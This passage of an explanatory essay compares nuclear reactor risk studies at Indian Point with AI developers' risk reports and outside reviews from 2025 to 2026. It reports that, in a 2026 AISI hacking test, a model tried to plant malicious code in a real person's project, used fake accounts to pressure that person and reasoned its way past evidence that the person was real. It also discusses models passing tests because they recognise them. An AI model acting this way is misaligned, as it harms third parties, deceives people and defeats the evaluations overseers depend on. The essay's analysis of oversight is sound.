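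The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" because the staff must also consider safety margins and backup protection, broadly as GAO had advised. For changes to a plant's licence, the staff treat an increase of less than one core-damage accident per million reactor-years as very small. Many errors cancel when analysts compare the plant before and after a change, but only if the study includes the accidents that the change would make more likely.

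### The missing report at Indian Point

Peer reviewers working to this standard check the estimates of how often the core would be damaged and how often a large early release would follow, but not the estimated cost of the harm. That cost became the subject of a long dispute when Entergy, the new owner of Indian Point, applied in 2007 to run units 2 and 3 for another 20 years.

Most owners seeking a license renewal have to list possible safety improvements and compare the cost of each with the harm it would prevent. As an invented example, suppose a new pump would prevent one accident in 100,000 reactor-years, and the accident would cost $20 billion. The pump would be worth $200,000 a year, or $4 million over 20 years before discounting future benefits. If the accident would actually cost $40 billion, the pump would be worth twice as much.

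New York State's attorney general argued that Entergy had underestimated the time and money needed to clean up radioactive land. According to *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC* (Lyman, 2016), Entergy had used default values from the early 1990s, as had every other owner that applied for license renewal. The attorney general's team traced the cost figures to an unpublished report from 1984. Neither Entergy nor the NRC staff could find it, and they had no other analysis to support the numbers.

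The licensing board accepted the values anyway. On 4 May 2016 the commissioners overturned its ruling and called for new calculations with different clean-up times and costs. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, welcomed the decision but pointed out that the NRC normally required these analyses only to be "reasonable" and did not require peer review. For years, owners had reused the same figures in successive applications, and nobody had asked where they came from until an opponent had the money and expertise to find out.

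In *Updated Response to Request for Additional Information*, Vitale (2017) gave Entergy's new results to the NRC. For the heaviest contamination, the company used the highest values the computer program allowed, which were one year of work and $100,000 per person. It also corrected property values that it had left in 1997 dollars. Together, the changes raised the expected economic cost of accidents by 126 to 133 percent. Even so, Entergy found no further improvements worth their cost.

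Two of Entergy's choices limit what this result shows. In January 2017 Entergy had agreed with New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper to close the plant early, so it counted benefits over 10 or 11 years instead of 20. The shorter period reduced the value of every improvement and made two no longer worthwhile. Vitale also explained that Entergy had not combined the higher clean-up costs with its usual allowance for more frequent accidents because it treated each as a separate test, an approach the NRC staff had accepted at another plant. Separate tests miss the combined effect if accidents are both more frequent and more expensive than expected, because the two errors multiply.

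According to the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* (2018), the board dismissed the remaining disputes on 13 March 2017 because of the agreement. Entergy submitted its revised results 18 days later, and nobody tested them at a hearing.

The commissioners had also confirmed in June 2016 that no law or regulation required them to make an owner install these improvements. Entergy had voluntarily made four of the 22 that its earlier analysis had found potentially worthwhile. Two of the four were devices, one for each unit, for forcing a steam generator's safety valve shut. The accidents missing from the owners' 1982 study included one in which such a valve stuck open after a tube broke. Unit 2 closed in April 2020 and unit 3 a year later, under an agreement that did not depend on any estimate of the risk.

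### Risk studies for new reactors

The NRC has no general rule requiring the owners of older plants to keep a full risk study, though they need one to request most risk-informed changes. Its rules are stricter for new plants with a combined licence to build and operate, such as the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Since 2007, applicants for these licences have had to do a risk study and send the NRC a description of it and its results. Once the plant is running, the owner must upgrade the study every four years. In the 1980s the NRC staff proposed a similar requirement for Indian Point, and the owners objected.

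For some newer designs, risk studies also help determine what the plant must withstand. In 2020 the NRC endorsed an industry method in which designers use a risk study to choose the accidents they must protect against and decide which equipment needs the strictest quality controls. TerraPower used this method in its 2024 application to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. In October 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors of any design, which would give risk studies a similar role.

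If the list of accidents that a plant must withstand comes partly from the applicant's own study, an accident that the analysts overlook may be missing from both the safety requirements and the risk estimate. Designers of new types of reactor also have few operating records, so they rely heavily on judgement and on experience with other machines to estimate failure rates. The NRC therefore still expects several layers of protection, including some against accidents that the study rates as very unlikely.

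## Risk reports by AI developers, 2025 to 2026

Like the owners of Zion and Indian Point, AI developers know their systems better than any outsider does and benefit commercially from a low estimate of risk. Since 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has published several reports on the risk from its own models, and an outside organization has published reviews of some of these reports.

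### Anthropic's reports and their reviewer

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came out on 28 October 2025. It concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. If companies and governments rely on AI to write critical code or inform decisions, a model could plant security flaws or skew the decisions, either because it had dangerous goals or because it made an innocent mistake where the stakes were high.

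Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report inside the company, and METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed it from outside. Anthropic cut some text from the public version because it could help people misuse a model or was commercially sensitive. It let both sets of reviewers read the cut text and asked them whether the cuts were appropriate. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also supplied other material. Both sets of reviewers endorsed the estimated level of risk but raised some doubts, and Anthropic edited the report in response.

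Anthropic, not a regulator, arranged METR's review, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes rules on selecting outside reviewers and on what they can see. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of models and computing credits. METR is therefore more independent than the consultants Commonwealth Edison hired to review the Zion study, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to see confidential information, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy.

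In February 2026 Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible". METR reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report and a revised draft it received on 3 March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes the evidence as "generally clearly represented", with some places where more analysis would help. METR (2026) expected the public version to change in line with the March draft.

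### A dispute over a survey

METR was much more critical of another report from February, in which Anthropic covered several kinds of risk. One section dealt with AI taking over research and development, which could speed up the creation of dangerous technology. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

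METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

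The small sample matters more than the miscount. Suppose, for example, that 15 people answer and all of them say the model could not do a researcher's job. At 95 percent confidence, up to 18 percent of the people they represent might still say it could. If one of the 15 had really left the question blank, that limit would rise only to 19 percent. Even a large survey would measure people's opinions of the model rather than what it can do.

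METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. The second reason was available only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether the release was safe.

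Anthropic then prepared changes to the section. METR reviewed them and still found the support inadequate in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Likelihoods in words

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models having unintended aims) from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure. Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a safety filter, and it revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. Its analysts had made an error like that of the Indian Point owners' analysts, who had counted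 on protection that was not in place.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument about misalignment as eight claims with likelihoods in words. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it "somewhat unlikely".
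- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it.
- Tests of the finished models make it "unlikely".

Several pieces of moderate evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they do not share a flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts initially see a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned. They run a test that all aligned models and half of misaligned models pass. A pass lowers their estimate to 11 percent, and a pass on a similar but independent test lowers it to 6 percent. If every misaligned model that passes the first test also passes the second, the estimate stays at 11 percent.

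A model that recognizes tests could pass many of them for that one reason, just as two pumps that share a power supply could fail together. Anthropic acknowledged that such awareness might be more common than it believed. The company also included Claude's review of the assessment. Claude might catch errors in the reasoning, but its review is weak evidence against hidden misalignment because a misaligned model would be an unreliable reviewer.

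### The test incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. The models were supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project, and created fake accounts to pressure that person to approve it.

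The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 affected real people or organizations. The two counts are consistent if the tenth run used GPT-5.6 Sol.

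AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Both found that the incident was possible because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. The Record reported that AISI accepted its test design had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covered this incident and three in the company's own testing, blamed both a failure of operational security and problems with the models' alignment.

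Anthropic also called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", and AISI, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), called it "a serious incident" although it caused no harm. Anthropic could have mostly blamed the test, and AISI could have mostly blamed the model, so these admissions are somewhat credible. However, the two organizations had discussed their findings with each other, so their agreement is not fully independent. AISI was also investigating its own test, and it gave METR the transcripts for a third review.

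In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. They went back to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 statements into its summary of earlier work, making clear that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

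Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials that included all 16 statements. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section with instructions not to attack reduced this to three of 25 trials.

The researchers called this "motivated reasoning". When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. In some answers it cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026. Every clearly invalid reason supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks over weighing evidence, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training process to check.

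### Why newer models did better

AISI then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each, and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
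| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the tests. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation, which is less flattering to Anthropic. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while Anthropic's later models raised it much more often.

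GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs its output described the results it was getting as fabricated. The researchers still counted its attacks as violations, since its instructions did not allow them even in a simulation.

Like a fragility curve for earthquakes, the percentages give the chance of failure under stress, not how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use. AISI made attacks more likely by choosing a difficult hacking task, a history of failed attempts, and no safeguards. To estimate that frequency from the 60 percent figure, an analyst would also need to know how often real users create such conditions and how often safeguards stop the attack.

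Outside experts put more emphasis on the lack of supervision. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the models. AISI and Anthropic could address that failure without settling their dispute about training.

### What the rules require

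The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring outside checks. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each one. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or an early search finds no one suitable. The company selects the evaluators and explains its choice to the AI Office.

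California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, including how they use outside assessors. With each new frontier model, they must summarize their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outsiders were involved. They can comply without involving any outsiders, as long as they disclose this. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

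A US presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the framework amounted to licensing in practice. That month the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the government's checks are.

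### The same questions at Indian Point

| | Indian Point, 1982 to 1983 | Anthropic's models, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Owners paid for the study, and the NRC paid for the review | Anthropic paid for its reports, and METR says it takes no payment for evaluations |
| Choice of reviewer | The NRC chose Sandia | Anthropic arranged METR's reviews |
| Access to the risk model | Reviewers had the event trees and fault trees, but not the owners' program for calculating harm | METR saw the uncut argument and some other confidential material |
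| Independent recalculation | Sandia calculated new accident frequencies | METR judged the argument and ran its own tests, but did not calculate a new total |
| Public hearing | 55 days, with cross-examination | None |

The choice of reviewer is probably the most important difference. The NRC could send Sandia to look for unexpected problems without the owners' consent, and could withhold a licence if the answers were unsatisfactory. METR can publish its disagreement, as it did over the survey, but cannot make Anthropic hand over records or change a product.

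Anthropic has sometimes offered wider access. For the investigation of the three incidents in its own testing, Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and question staff, who could share confidential information. The initial agreement lasted eight weeks.

AI reviewers can experiment on the system itself, which is a great advantage over Sandia's reviewers, who could not melt reactor cores repeatedly to measure how often the containment held. AISI could run Mythos 5 hundreds of times in a simulation, watch it go wrong and read its reasoning.

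A hearing would let critics question the developer's analysts directly, which none of the three sets of rules provides for. At Indian Point, though, the hearings did little to bring about the main repairs. A hearing on an AI model would probably be most useful for making confidential evidence public.

### Can analysts calculate frequencies for AI?

More fundamentally, the comparison with reactors is limited because the owners and the NRC used the same method and could usually trace a disagreement to a particular number, such as how often a cooling pipe would break. They also had records of failures in pumps, valves and generators, many of which had hardly changed in years.

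AI developers have nothing equivalent for the aims or abilities of a model. A new model may replace the old one within months, and experience with one may not apply to the next. The most important kinds of failure are also hard to break down into parts with separate failure rates. And unlike a diesel generator, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, proposes a procedure for tracing paths from a model's abilities to harm in society. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands and record their reasons. The method uses scenarios, as a reactor study does, but replaces most of the failure data with structured judgement.

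Barrett, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, went further in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also from 2025. They built nine models of cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $30 million. An analyst can then see which change matters most and which safeguard would reduce the harm most.

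The SaferAI team asked human experts, and AI models simulating experts, to convert scores on hacking tests into these probabilities. They combined the answers by random sampling to get a range of results. The conversion from test scores is the weakest step, because a model that solves more test problems does not necessarily succeed in more real attacks. Records of actual attacks could eventually improve the estimates. Estimates for the sabotage described in Anthropic's reports would be much harder to improve this way, because the model itself is the attacker and there are no recorded catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.
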